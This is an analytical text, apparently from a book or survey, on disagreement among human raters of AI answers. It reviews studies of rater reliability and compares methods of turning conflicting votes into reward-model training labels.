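If raters disagree because they know too little, experts should agree. Jafari and colleagues tested this with three certified psychiatrists, who rated 360 answers to invented mental health messages. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the answers, and the psychiatrists did not know which model had written which. They scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity of potential harm, empathy, and "boundaries" (how clearly an answer conveys the limits of an AI). Before rating, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales together and discussing practice ratings. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each of them for 45 to 60 minutes.

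Agreement was poor on all eight factors. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers and not from the raters. The correlation ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and under the guidelines they used, anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range to 0.223–0.556. Disagreement was greatest on answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts and smallest on those about ADHD. Disagreement on suicide exceeded that on ADHD by only 0.14 points on the five-point scale, though the researchers ruled out chance as the cause.

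In the interviews, the psychiatrists described different approaches to judging answers. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and was fairly content if it could not. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold answer as a failure if it made the person close the chat. Expert C stressed cultural context and wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, whereas expert A thought it enough that an answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

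This difference explains most of the disagreement on boundaries. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while expert A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. Alpha for this factor was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as disagreement worse than chance. They add that when expert A gave a 4, expert C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. But expert C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases, so the two were applying different standards to every answer and hardly disagreeing about particular ones. Such a difference in standards would be expected to make alpha negative. If three raters each gave every answer their own fixed score, alpha would be about −0.5.

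A rater who scores everything a point lower than a colleague will still pick the same winner from a pair of answers, so preference data based on comparisons would probably show less disagreement than these scores do. Some disagreement would remain, because the experts also differed in how they related one quality to another. The correlation between scores for empathy and boundaries was 0.90 for expert B and 0.40 for expert A.

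Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects principled differences rather than measurement error. The interviews and the steady gaps between raters support this for the boundaries factor. The conclusion is less certain for the other factors, because no rater scored the same answer twice, so we cannot tell whether raters applied their standards consistently. It is also unclear whether expert C was the strictest rater. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every factor but later treat high harm scores as meaning more harm, so expert C may have found the answers either the most dangerous or the least.

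The study used three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, and no lay raters for comparison, so it cannot establish how much expertise helps. It does show that professional training and shared instructions are not always enough to produce agreement. Psychiatrists have trouble agreeing even when they see patients in person. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the profession's diagnostic manual in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

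Some of the disagreement arose because the psychiatrists knew nothing about the person who would read the answer. Expert B pointed out that the same answer could suit one patient and harm another, and said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." The PostgreSQL prompt had the same problem, but here a wrong guess can do serious harm.

### The debate over one correct label

Researchers in language technology long assumed that every item in a dataset had one correct label, often called the gold label. To find it, they usually take the majority vote, have the annotators discuss their differences, bring in a tie-breaker, or set aside the items that caused trouble (Kraus and Kroll, 2025, *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*). The assumption is correct for some tasks. If two people count how often the name "Susan" appears in a document and get different totals, at least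 one has miscounted, and keeping both totals would preserve the mistake. Researchers sometimes need a single reference even when they expect people to differ, for example when they want one good summary to compare others against.

The main critics of this view thought that using a gold label lost information. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement often comes from real ambiguity in the material. Basile and colleagues took up the point in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021), and Plank (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for legitimate differences in how people label.

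In an example from Xu and colleagues, 100 people read that technological advances generally come in waves, and judged whether it followed that advances in electronics come in waves. Eighty-two said it did, 17 said it might or might not, and one saw a contradiction. The gold label would be that it follows, which would leave out the doubt of the 17, who had correctly noticed that what holds for technology in general need not hold for electronics.

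Xu and colleagues go further and argue that developers should preserve variation as a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself. In their account, researchers first discarded variation as noise and later valued it as a signal that could improve a system's performance. Language models now influence people's decisions and political beliefs, and Xu and colleagues think the data should include the range of human values. If preserving disagreement costs money and improves no test score, a developer who values it only as a signal could drop it, whereas Xu and colleagues accept the extra cost.

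They also answer the objection that a system often has to behave in one way. A court issues a single binding ruling but publishes the dissenting opinions, which later judges can use. A developer could likewise choose one behaviour and record who disagreed and why. However, Xu and colleagues admit that telling variation from error remains difficult. Asking annotators to explain their labels helps but does not fully solve the problem. Until the two can be separated, a rule to preserve all disagreement will also preserve labels chosen by mistake.

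Kraus and Kroll propose removing avoidable disagreement first and keeping what is left. They recommend that developers write clear instructions, train raters on practice items, keep sessions short so that people do not tire, and run a small pilot to see what raters disagree about. If the pilot shows that the instructions are ambiguous, the developer should fix them. If raters are drawing on their own beliefs and experience, as when they judge whether a remark is sexist, the developer should stop trying to make them agree and recruit people who represent the eventual users.

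They warn against overdoing the first step. In a UCLA study of television violence, researchers pursued agreement between coders so intently that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have agreed with. Jafari and colleagues similarly worry that prolonged discussion between experts may lead to conformity instead of better judgment.

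Kraus and Kroll's own case study shows that raters can still disagree widely after careful preparation. The researchers had to choose between two filters meant to stop a workplace chatbot from answering controversial questions. Eighty people, selected to resemble the chatbot's users, judged whether 50 questions called for a subjective or value-based answer. Each received an explanation of the terms, an example and a practice question, and those who failed an attention check were excluded. Alpha was still only 0.21. The researchers then averaged the answers and chose the stricter filter, so the disagreement they had carefully preserved had little visible effect on the decision.

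Kraus and Kroll's order of work is the most practical of these proposals, because developers do not have to decide in advance whether disagreement is error or opinion. But they sort whole tasks by how subjective they are, which is a weakness for preference data. A single preference pair can involve a factual error, an ambiguous request and a question of taste, and the average diverging pair in Zhang and colleagues' sample had more than one cause of disagreement. Developers therefore have to sort these causes as well as the tasks.

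### What instructions can settle

A useful test is whether two raters would still disagree if they had the same information and had checked the same facts. Disagreement over unclear requests would mostly disappear. If the prompt stated that the user wanted a simulated command line, few raters would prefer the description. Much of the disagreement over complexity would also disappear if raters knew whether the user was a physicist or a curious teenager, as would much of the disagreement between experts who imagine different patients. A developer who writes the prompts can add these details. When the prompts come from real users, the developer can instead use the instructions to tell raters which reading to assume or whether to favour an answer that asks for clarification.

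Disagreements over factual errors, and over refusals based on a supposed inability to do the task, also call mainly for better checking. Raters need time, reference material or relevant training to notice that an answer solves the wrong problem or that a supposedly impossible sum is easy to work out. Raters who have all seen an error may still disagree about how much it matters in an otherwise good answer, and further checking won't settle that.

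More information can't settle disagreements about aesthetic taste, such as which recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" is better. The developer has to decide whose taste to follow or whether to serve several tastes. Many disputes over safety refusals are similar. Two raters can agree on what an answer about disciplining pets contains and how people might use it, but still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

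Disagreements about length and format are harder to classify. A developer can instruct raters to prefer short answers without headings, and agreement will rise. But unlike a note about what the user wanted, this instruction supplies a preference, so the data record the developer's taste instead of the raters'. The same would happen if the psychiatrists' scoring guide required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, because expert A could follow the rule without thinking it right. Such a rule is reasonable if the developer is the reference evaluator and wants raters to apply the developer's judgment. If the aim is to learn what users or psychiatrists think, the rule hides that information.

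When settling a disagreement means choosing between experts, Jafari and colleagues recommend asking each expert to state their approach before rating, and recording that approach with the scores. They also suggest measuring reliability separately for each quality before deciding how to combine the ratings. A developer could then average the scores for active listening, where the psychiatrists agreed most, and explicitly choose a standard for boundaries, where averaging expert A's 4 and expert C's 2 would produce a standard that neither holds.

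## Separating unstable ratings from real opinions

In most preference datasets, as in the study of the three psychiatrists, each rater judges an item only once, so mistakes and firm opinions can produce identical data.

### Asking the same rater twice

Suppose everyone prefers answer A, but each rater picks B by mistake 25% of the time. Or suppose nobody makes mistakes, and 75% of raters firmly prefer A while 25% firmly prefer B. In both cases, two raters drawn at random agree 62.5% of the time, and hiring more raters for this pair would only measure that rate more precisely. Asking the same raters again a week later would distinguish the two cases, because the error-prone raters would repeat their own answers 62.5% of the time and the raters with firm opinions 100% of the time.

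Real groups usually combine instability with differences of opinion. For a choice between two answers, the disagreement splits neatly:

disagreement between raters = raters' disagreement with themselves + 2 × variance between raters

The variance measures how much the probability of choosing A differs from rater to rater. If every rater chooses A 75% of the time, the variance is zero and all the disagreement comes from unstable ratings. If three quarters of raters always choose A and the rest never do, the variance is 0.1875, and twice that accounts for the full 37.5% chance that two randomly chosen raters disagree.

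Asking raters to judge the same item twice works only if they reconsider it the second time, because those who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are. A rater who misreads an instruction the same way both times can also appear to hold a real opinion. A changed answer can look careless even when the rater had a good reason to change their mind.

*Consistency is Key* (2023) reviewed more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that measured raters' agreement with themselves. It also reports a new retest, which used 50 items from each of four datasets, all chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled every item twice, two weeks apart. They agreed with one another 66.7% of the time and with themselves 74.2% of the time. One task had two possible labels, offensive or not offensive. On that task, workers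 disagreed with one another on 31.7% of items and with themselves on 25.6%. By the formula above, only about six of the 31.7 percentage points, or a fifth, came from stable differences between people.

A retest shows whether a rating is stable, but not why. The researchers hoped to sort items by comparing how often raters agreed with their own earlier ratings and how often they agreed with one another. Items on which raters were consistent but disagreed with one another would be subjective, and items on which they were also inconsistent would be ambiguous or badly labelled. To test this, two researchers read the items and labelled each one subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels were almost unrelated to the agreement figures, but the two hardly agreed with each other on some tasks, so their labels were a poor standard for the test.

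Preferences between model answers can be just as unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to each of several questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and favoured the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, that gap could be due to chance, and some participants may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the opposite answer. The researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the "much better" judgments. It predicted them with 72.8% accuracy, close to the 73.9% rate at which participants repeated them.

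Instability isn't always the main cause of disagreement. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a statistical model that separates the effects of items, annotators and pairings of annotators. In its case study, disagreement came mostly from stable tendencies of individual annotators. A developer therefore can't assume that an instability rate measured on one dataset applies to another.

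### Estimating each rater's errors from the votes

When a dataset has no repeated items, a developer can try to infer each rater's reliability from the votes alone. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced the standard method for doing so. They were concerned with patient records, where observers make errors and nobody knows the patient's true response. As *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) explains, the method alternates between guessing the labels and grading the raters:

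1. Guess the correct label of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and count how often each rater gave each label when it was right and when it was wrong.
3. Recalculate the probability that each label is correct, giving more weight to raters with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

In the simplest case, with two equally common labels, a vote from a rater with accuracy a multiplies the odds of that rater's choice by a / (1 − a). A rater who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9, and one who is right half the time leaves them unchanged. The method can therefore choose one good rater's label over the label chosen by several bad ones, which a majority vote never does.

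Weighting raters by how often they agree with the consensus can mistake a minority for bad raters. Suppose ten raters judge 100 pairs, with the order of the answers shuffled. On 60 pairs, all ten prefer the same answer. The other 40 pairs differ mainly in length, and eight raters always prefer the longer answer and two the shorter. Nobody makes a mistake, and everyone would vote the same way next week. The majority vote sides with the eight on every pair, so their estimated accuracy is 100% and that of the other two is 60%. Recalculating the labels with these accuracies as weights gives the same labels, so the process stops.

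A rater who copied the majority on 20 pairs and tossed a coin on the other 80 would also score about 60%, so the method gives this rater the same low weight as the dissenters. A retest would easily separate them, because the coin-tosser would repeat about 60% of their earlier choices and the dissenters would repeat all of theirs.

The low weight matters most when only a few raters judge each pair. Suppose both dissenters and one of the eight judge a new pair that also differs in length, and we cap the estimated accuracy of the one from the eight at 99%. The short answer wins the vote 2 to 1, but the method favours the long answer by 44 to 1, because the one vote for the long answer multiplies its odds by 99 and the two votes for the short answer divide them by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If the dissenters disagreed with the majority on more than half of all pairs, their estimated accuracy would fall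 below 50%, and the method would count their votes for short answers as evidence that long answers are correct.

All this is desirable if the two dissenters rated the 40 pairs differently because they had a fact wrong, but if the disagreement was over taste, the method has removed an opinion held by a fifth of the raters.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, measured the effect in a simulation with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels for each of 500 items. Majority voting, Dawid-Skene and three related methods all recovered the majority's opinions well, but they became less accurate for the minority as the groups disagreed on more of the items. Their own method, NUTMEG, estimates a separate correct label for each group and counts a vote as an error only if it differs from the rater's own group. As disagreement between the groups grew, NUTMEG recovered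 the minority's opinions more accurately than the other methods did, with no significant loss of accuracy for the majority. Its estimates of each rater's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, one of the older methods.

NUTMEG requires each rater's group membership and enough votes from each group. In simulations with some careless labelling, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a group making up 30% of raters, but a group making up 10% needed more than 15. On real data, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted judgments of politeness better than models trained on the alternatives, but did not differ significantly on offensiveness. NUTMEG also assumes that members of a group agree whenever they are paying attention. Since demographic groups explain little of the disagreement over preferences, it would still treat many stable individual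 tastes as errors.

### Treating disagreement as flipped labels

Some methods for training reward models handle noise without estimating anything about individual raters. They assume that a fixed fraction ε of the labels is the wrong way round:

P(A recorded as better) = (1 − ε) × P(A beats B) + ε × P(B beats A)

The Bradley-Terry model already allows for inconsistent choices, but mainly between answers of similar quality. If A scores five points more than B, the predicted probability of a vote for B is only 0.7%. If a rater does vote for B, perhaps by clicking the wrong button, that vote has a loss of 5.0 and shifts the scores strongly. If the model also assumes that 10% of votes are flipped, the loss is about 2.3 and the vote shifts the scores much less.

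Another approach keeps the ordinary loss but corrects it for the expected flips:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

If flips are random and ε is right, this equals the loss on clean labels on average.

Both approaches need a value for ε, which can't be estimated from the votes on a pair alone. If 70% of raters choose A, the true share may be 70% with no flips or 75% with a flip rate of 10%. Setting ε too high can hide a real minority. If raters hold firm opinions and split 75–25, the formula with ε set to 25% implies that everyone prefers A. Retesting raters gives a better basis for estimating ε. Self-agreement of 68%, as in the memory study, would imply a flip rate of 20% if errors were independent and every change were a reversal (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

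Flipped labels can damage a reward model without lowering its accuracy much. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on the HH dataset after randomly reversing between 0 and 50% of the labels. With 10% reversed, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving when 16% of labels were reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one.

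A smaller gap does not by itself mean the rankings are bad. If A should win 90% of the time, the right gap is 2.2. Flipping 16% of the labels lowers A's recorded share to 77% and the right gap to 1.2, but A still ranks first. Stronger evidence comes from Wu's test, in which the reward models chose the best of up to 64 answers. The benefit of choosing shrank as more labels were flipped, and vanished at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The reward models trained on flipped labels still gave rising scores to the answers they chose, so a developer watching those scores would have seen apparent progress.

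Raters probably change their minds most about close pairs, so flips are unlikely to be spread evenly. Wu found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps did far more damage than reversing those on the 30% with the largest. However, this test exaggerates the problem because it reversed every label in the chosen group, while raters with no preference would reverse only about half.

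### Four kinds of response

Flip models treat every unstable rating as the same kind of error. Ghafouri and colleagues instead sort responses into four types that should be handled differently. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored model answers during conversations.

| Type | What happens | Scores one rater gave the same answer | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
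| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret the response cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read the answer | 47 and 1 for an answer that only repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen the raters |
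| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, which may not be settled | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a remark about people who lead insurrections | Train on it |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Later research on decisions showed that people may choose A over B yet rate B higher, or choose differently when a 10% death rate is described as a 90% survival rate. Such judgments are called constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that these can be worth keeping in the data. If someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, it may be reasonable to train on that as a weak preference for A, provided the person's choice changes because of relevant considerations and not the wording or the order of the answers.

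In Wu's study, fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, this page secretly showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen, and they failed to notice in 91% of cases. One person had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate" although it called Lucifer a planet. Participants could no longer see the two answers side by side, however, so they may have forgotten which one they had picked. The result shows that a rater's explanation is weak evidence of a firm opinion, but not that the rater would choose differently on a second reading.

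To tell the types apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether a rater gives the same response later, with different wording, and with the answers in the opposite order. They also suggest comparing the rater's responses to related questions. These checks would not reveal that one rater consistently takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

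### How common inconsistency is

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had the same 100 people rate 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible), using their own values. Neither dataset includes a planned retest, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find similar prompts rated by the same person. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

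But the paired prompts were similar, not necessarily identical, and PRISM raters were scoring the answers. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical answers, so in the other 71 the rater may have liked one answer better. The estimate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. An appendix gives a rate of 54.9% for a pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, with no explanation of why the two pools differ so much.

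The PluriHarms figure has a more serious problem. All 673 pairs of ratings come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues considered only three of those equivalent. The other four differed in ways that should affect the ratings. In one pair, one prompt asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details it keeps about students. In 106 of the 240 supposedly inconsistent cases, the rater gave a clearly higher harm score to the prompt the researchers also thought more harmful. On the three equivalent pairs, about 29% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

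Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical but the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found 25 non-attitudes (57%), 14 constructed preferences (32%), four measurement artifacts and one genuine but unsettled preference. These figures don't estimate how common each type is, because the sample leaves out identical repeats that received similar scores.

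The classification depends on the researchers' reading of the content. They report that every inconsistency in rating greetings and other generic remarks was a non-attitude, but they defined non-attitudes partly by the lack of any plausible basis for a preference, so the result almost follows from the definition. A polite reply to a thank-you might also deserve different scores in different conversations.

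### Whether to remove inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency distorts the combined judgments. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points, although the paper's abstract presents the full gap as the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

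The abstract also reports that filtering flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix simulation with panels of five raters, panels drawn from the more consistent half reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may explain the abstract's figure, but only the 17 come from removing inconsistent raters. Panels drawn from a random half would probably also flip some verdicts, especially since Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

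It is also doubtful that the less consistent half of the raters were unreliable. This part of the study measured how much each person's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, relative to random sets of prompts they rated. It didn't use repeated or equivalent prompts. A rater who distinguishes a researcher's question about self-harm from a request for instructions will therefore look less consistent than one who treats nearly every prompt about self-harm as dangerous, and PluriHarms contains prompts of graded severity that invite such distinctions. Removing the less consistent raters makes the dataset stricter because those raters are more permissive. If their permissiveness is a real opinion, filtering replaces the group's judgment with that of its stricter members.

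One objection is that the raters were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that these inconsistencies vary with wording and content. But they give no analysis of attention checks to support the first claim, and inattention would also explain why one greeting scored 10, 50 and 100.

Another objection is that a richer noise model, with separate parameters for each rater and item, could account for the inconsistency. One reply is that the inconsistency leans toward permissive ratings, which standard noise models handle badly, but a model that lets each rater be more or less strict could correct for much of that. A more convincing reply is that the four types need different remedies. Extra parameters can reduce the weight of a confusing question, but someone still has to notice that it is confusing and rewrite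 it.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering or weighting raters by these checks produces a better reward model. They also found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predict which raters will be inconsistent, so developers have to test for inconsistency directly.

### A procedure for new data

The simplest test is to have raters judge some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. If five raters judge 2,000 items each at $0.50 per judgment, repeating 5% gives 100 repeats per rater and adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a minimum of 15–20 repeats per rater, but that is much less informative than 100 and too few for confident decisions about individuals. With 20 repeats of a two-way choice, a rater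 answering at random would match at least 14 of their earlier answers about 6% of the time.

Half of the repeated pairs should show the two answers in the original order and half in the opposite order. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study in which people rated how similar two answers were, reversed the order of every repeated pair. Raters gave the same overall score both times in 16 of 24 cases, but when a score did change, the design couldn't separate the effect of order from ordinary inconsistency. The study also included pairs of identical answers as an attention check, and raters gave them the maximum similarity score in 46 of 48 judgments.

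Rewording a question takes more care, because a small change can alter its meaning. "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" mean the same thing, but adding "complete" to a question about accuracy introduces a new criterion. The simplest test is to give each rater one version and compare the average ratings. Giving the same raters both versions, some days apart, shows more clearly whose judgment depends on the wording.

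Raters also need a way to say that they have no preference. If they are forced to choose, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, their answers count as preferences even when they have none. Developers should offer "equally good" and "can't judge" as separate options, since a rater may be sure that two answers are equal. They shouldn't penalise raters for using either one.

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
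|---|---|---|
| One rater often changes on exact repeats, while others are steady on the same items | Inattention, confusion or no opinion | Check the attention items and talk to the rater, then reduce the weight of their votes or exclude them if the problem continues |
| Many raters change on the same item | A close call, an unclear request or nothing to have a preference about | Clarify the item if possible; otherwise treat it as a weak preference or leave it out |
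| Choices change mainly when the answers swap places | Position affects the choice | Randomise the order and combine judgments from both orders |
| Choices are steady on exact repeats but change with the wording | A constructed preference, or wording that changed the meaning | Revise the question, and don't treat the result under one wording as a firm opinion |
| Many raters choose "can't judge" | Missing information or expertise | Add context or find qualified raters, and don't convert these responses into ties |
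| A rater is steady on every check but disagrees with others | A real opinion, a different reading of the criteria or a persistent mistake | Ask for the reasons and keep the vote unless they reveal an error |

Raters who consistently disagree with the majority need the most careful handling, because they pass every consistency check whether they are right or wrong. If the question has a factual answer, the developer can look it up. If a rater has understood "helpful" differently from everyone else, defining it more clearly and collecting a new rating may resolve the disagreement. If a rater has read both answers, understood the question and still prefers the shorter one, that preference should count as a dissenting opinion, however reliable the majority appears.

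## Majority votes, averages and vote shares as training labels

Attentive raters will still disagree on some pairs even when the questions are clear, and the developer has to give the training algorithm a label for every pair.

### Five ways to label one pair

Suppose five raters compare answers A and B on a scale from −2 (A is much better) to +2 (B is much better). Three slightly prefer A and choose −1, while two strongly prefer B and choose +2.

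| Method | Label | What the reward model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A wins | One example in which A beats B |
| Average | +0.2 | A narrow win for B, or a tie after rounding |
| Unanimous pairs only | None | Nothing, because the pair drops out |
| Every rating kept | Three votes for A, two for B | Five examples, some of which contradict others |
| Soft label | 60% for A | One example with a target probability of 60% |

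The majority vote and the average favour different answers. The average reflects how strongly raters feel, so here two strong preferences outweigh three slight ones. That is reasonable if a 2 means the same to everyone, but some people use the ends of a scale more readily than others.

Like majority votes, soft labels usually ignore the strength of each rater's preference. The method in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts "slightly better" and "clearly better" as one vote each and splits a tie into half a vote for each side. Two votes for A, two ties and one vote for B therefore also give a soft label of 60%, although that panel is much less divided than the one above. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) mentions another option, which is to ask raters for probabilities directly.

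### How the label affects the score gap

A soft label needs only a small change to the Bradley-Terry loss. If p is the vote share for A, then

loss = −p × log P(A beats B) − (1 − p) × log P(B beats A)

For a 3-to-2 split in favor of A, p is 0.6, and the loss is smallest when the model also gives A a 60% chance of winning. That takes a score gap of log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. A majority label (a hard label) sets p to 1, which removes the second term, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

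| Score gap in A's favour | P(A beats B) | Loss with a 60% soft label | Loss with a majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.01 | 0.007 |

In practice, the gap between the two scores stays finite because training stops and similar pairs often have opposite majority labels. But the label itself doesn't limit the gap, even when the raters split 3 to 2. Large gaps matter when the scores are used to train a language model. If a reward model learns a large gap from contested pairs that differ mainly in length, a longer response can outscore a shorter one despite a fault that every rater would have minded.

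Training on every rating separately has the same target as training on a soft label, because the average loss over a pair's votes equals the loss on the soft label. But a pair with five raters counts more than a pair with three, unless the developer weights the votes so that each pair counts equally. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that the expected loss is also the same if the training algorithm draws one of an item's votes at random each time it reaches that item.

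They tested these methods on 10,000 small photographs that many people had sorted into categories. Models trained on majority labels were almost as accurate as models trained on soft labels (85.7% and 86.9%), but they were much worse at predicting how people's votes would divide, with a loss of 0.73 compared with 0.51. Measuring only accuracy would have missed most of this difference. Drawing a new vote on every pass through the data worked as well as soft labels, but keeping the same vote for 50 passes raised the loss to 0.67. Photographs usually have a correct label, so the effects may differ in size for preferences.

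For reward models that predict ratings directly, training on every rating is equivalent to training on the average, because the average minimizes the squared error either way. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 therefore produce the same target as three ratings of 3.

Vote shares from small panels are rough estimates. If all five raters choose A, the soft label is 100%, which is the same as a majority label and places no limit on the gap. *VPO* (2024) uses a Bayesian estimate of the underlying vote share instead of the raw count. If all vote shares are equally likely beforehand, that estimate is (votes for A + 1) / (all votes + 2). A 3-to-2 split then becomes 57%, and a 5-to-0 split becomes 86%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.8. With a split of 300 to 200, the correction hardly changes the estimate.

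### How majority voting shrinks a minority

Suppose 20% of people prefer short answers, and a developer draws a new random panel for each of many pairs that differ in length. In a panel of three, the short answer wins if at least two of the raters belong to that minority, which has a probability of

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

When three raters vote on each pair, about a tenth of the majority labels match the preference of a minority that makes up a fifth of the population. With five raters, only 5.8% do. Keeping only unanimous pairs reduces the minority's share of the labels much more.

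| Share of labels that favour the minority's view | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 9 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rating kept, or soft labels | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Majority vote | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 20% | 1.5% | 0.1% | Below 0.001% |

Larger panels make the majority label more likely to match what most people prefer, but they also make the labels understate how many people disagree. For example, if 40% of people hold the minority view, that view wins only about 32% of the labels when five raters vote on each.

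A reward model trained on these majority labels will overstate the majority's preference for long answers. An 80–20 split corresponds to a score gap of 1.4, but the labels imply a gap of 2.2 with panels of three and 2.8 with panels of five. Soft labels avoid this exaggeration, but the long answer still comes out ahead because the reward model gives each answer a single score, which ranks answers by their Borda count.

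### Whose judgments majority labels leave out

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, compared individual annotators' labels with the majority label on eight yes-or-no tasks about hate speech, sentiment and emotion. Of the 82 annotators who judged whether a text expressed disgust, 27 had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. Agreement was similarly low for more than 450 of the 1,481 annotators who judged sentiment. Some of these annotators may have been careless. Kappa also tends to be low for rare labels, and disgust was one of 28 emotions in its dataset.

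The sentiment dataset included annotators' backgrounds. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label, significantly higher than the 0.37 for Black annotators. Political moderates averaged 0.42, conservatives 0.40 and liberals 0.38, but those differences could be due to chance, as could the difference between men and women.

The racial difference is small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.26. If we pick one Black and one White annotator at random, the Black annotator will have the lower agreement with the majority about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if race made no difference. The reported test also implies about 2,390 observations, but the dataset has only 1,481 annotators. Some people may therefore have been counted more than once, which would make the p-value of 0.03 too low.

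How well majority labels reflect a group's judgments may depend more on the group's size than on which group it is. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes groups' safety judgments as sets of rules, and reports that most demographic groups considered some content unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. Majority labels missed less of the disagreement from Gen Z, people with degrees, women and white people, each of which was the majority group in its category. But the rules could only mark content as more unsafe, so the method couldn't find content that a group considered safe but the majority considered unsafe.

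A diverse pool of raters doesn't fully solve the problem. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) points out that when few people judge each item, the panel is less likely to include someone with the relevant background. If a group makes up 10% of raters, 73% of three-person panels and 59% of five-person panels will include none of its members. Many projects also let one person label as many items as they like, so a few prolific raters can dominate the data. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard, 2024), a study of sexism detection, warns that relying on expert opinion or removing raters who seem unreliable can also silence valid minority views.

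Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend that developers publish every annotator's labels, preferably anonymously, along with background information where they can share it responsibly. Other researchers can then calculate majority labels or vote shares themselves. They cannot recover the individual votes from a majority label, or tell from vote shares whether the same people dissent each time.

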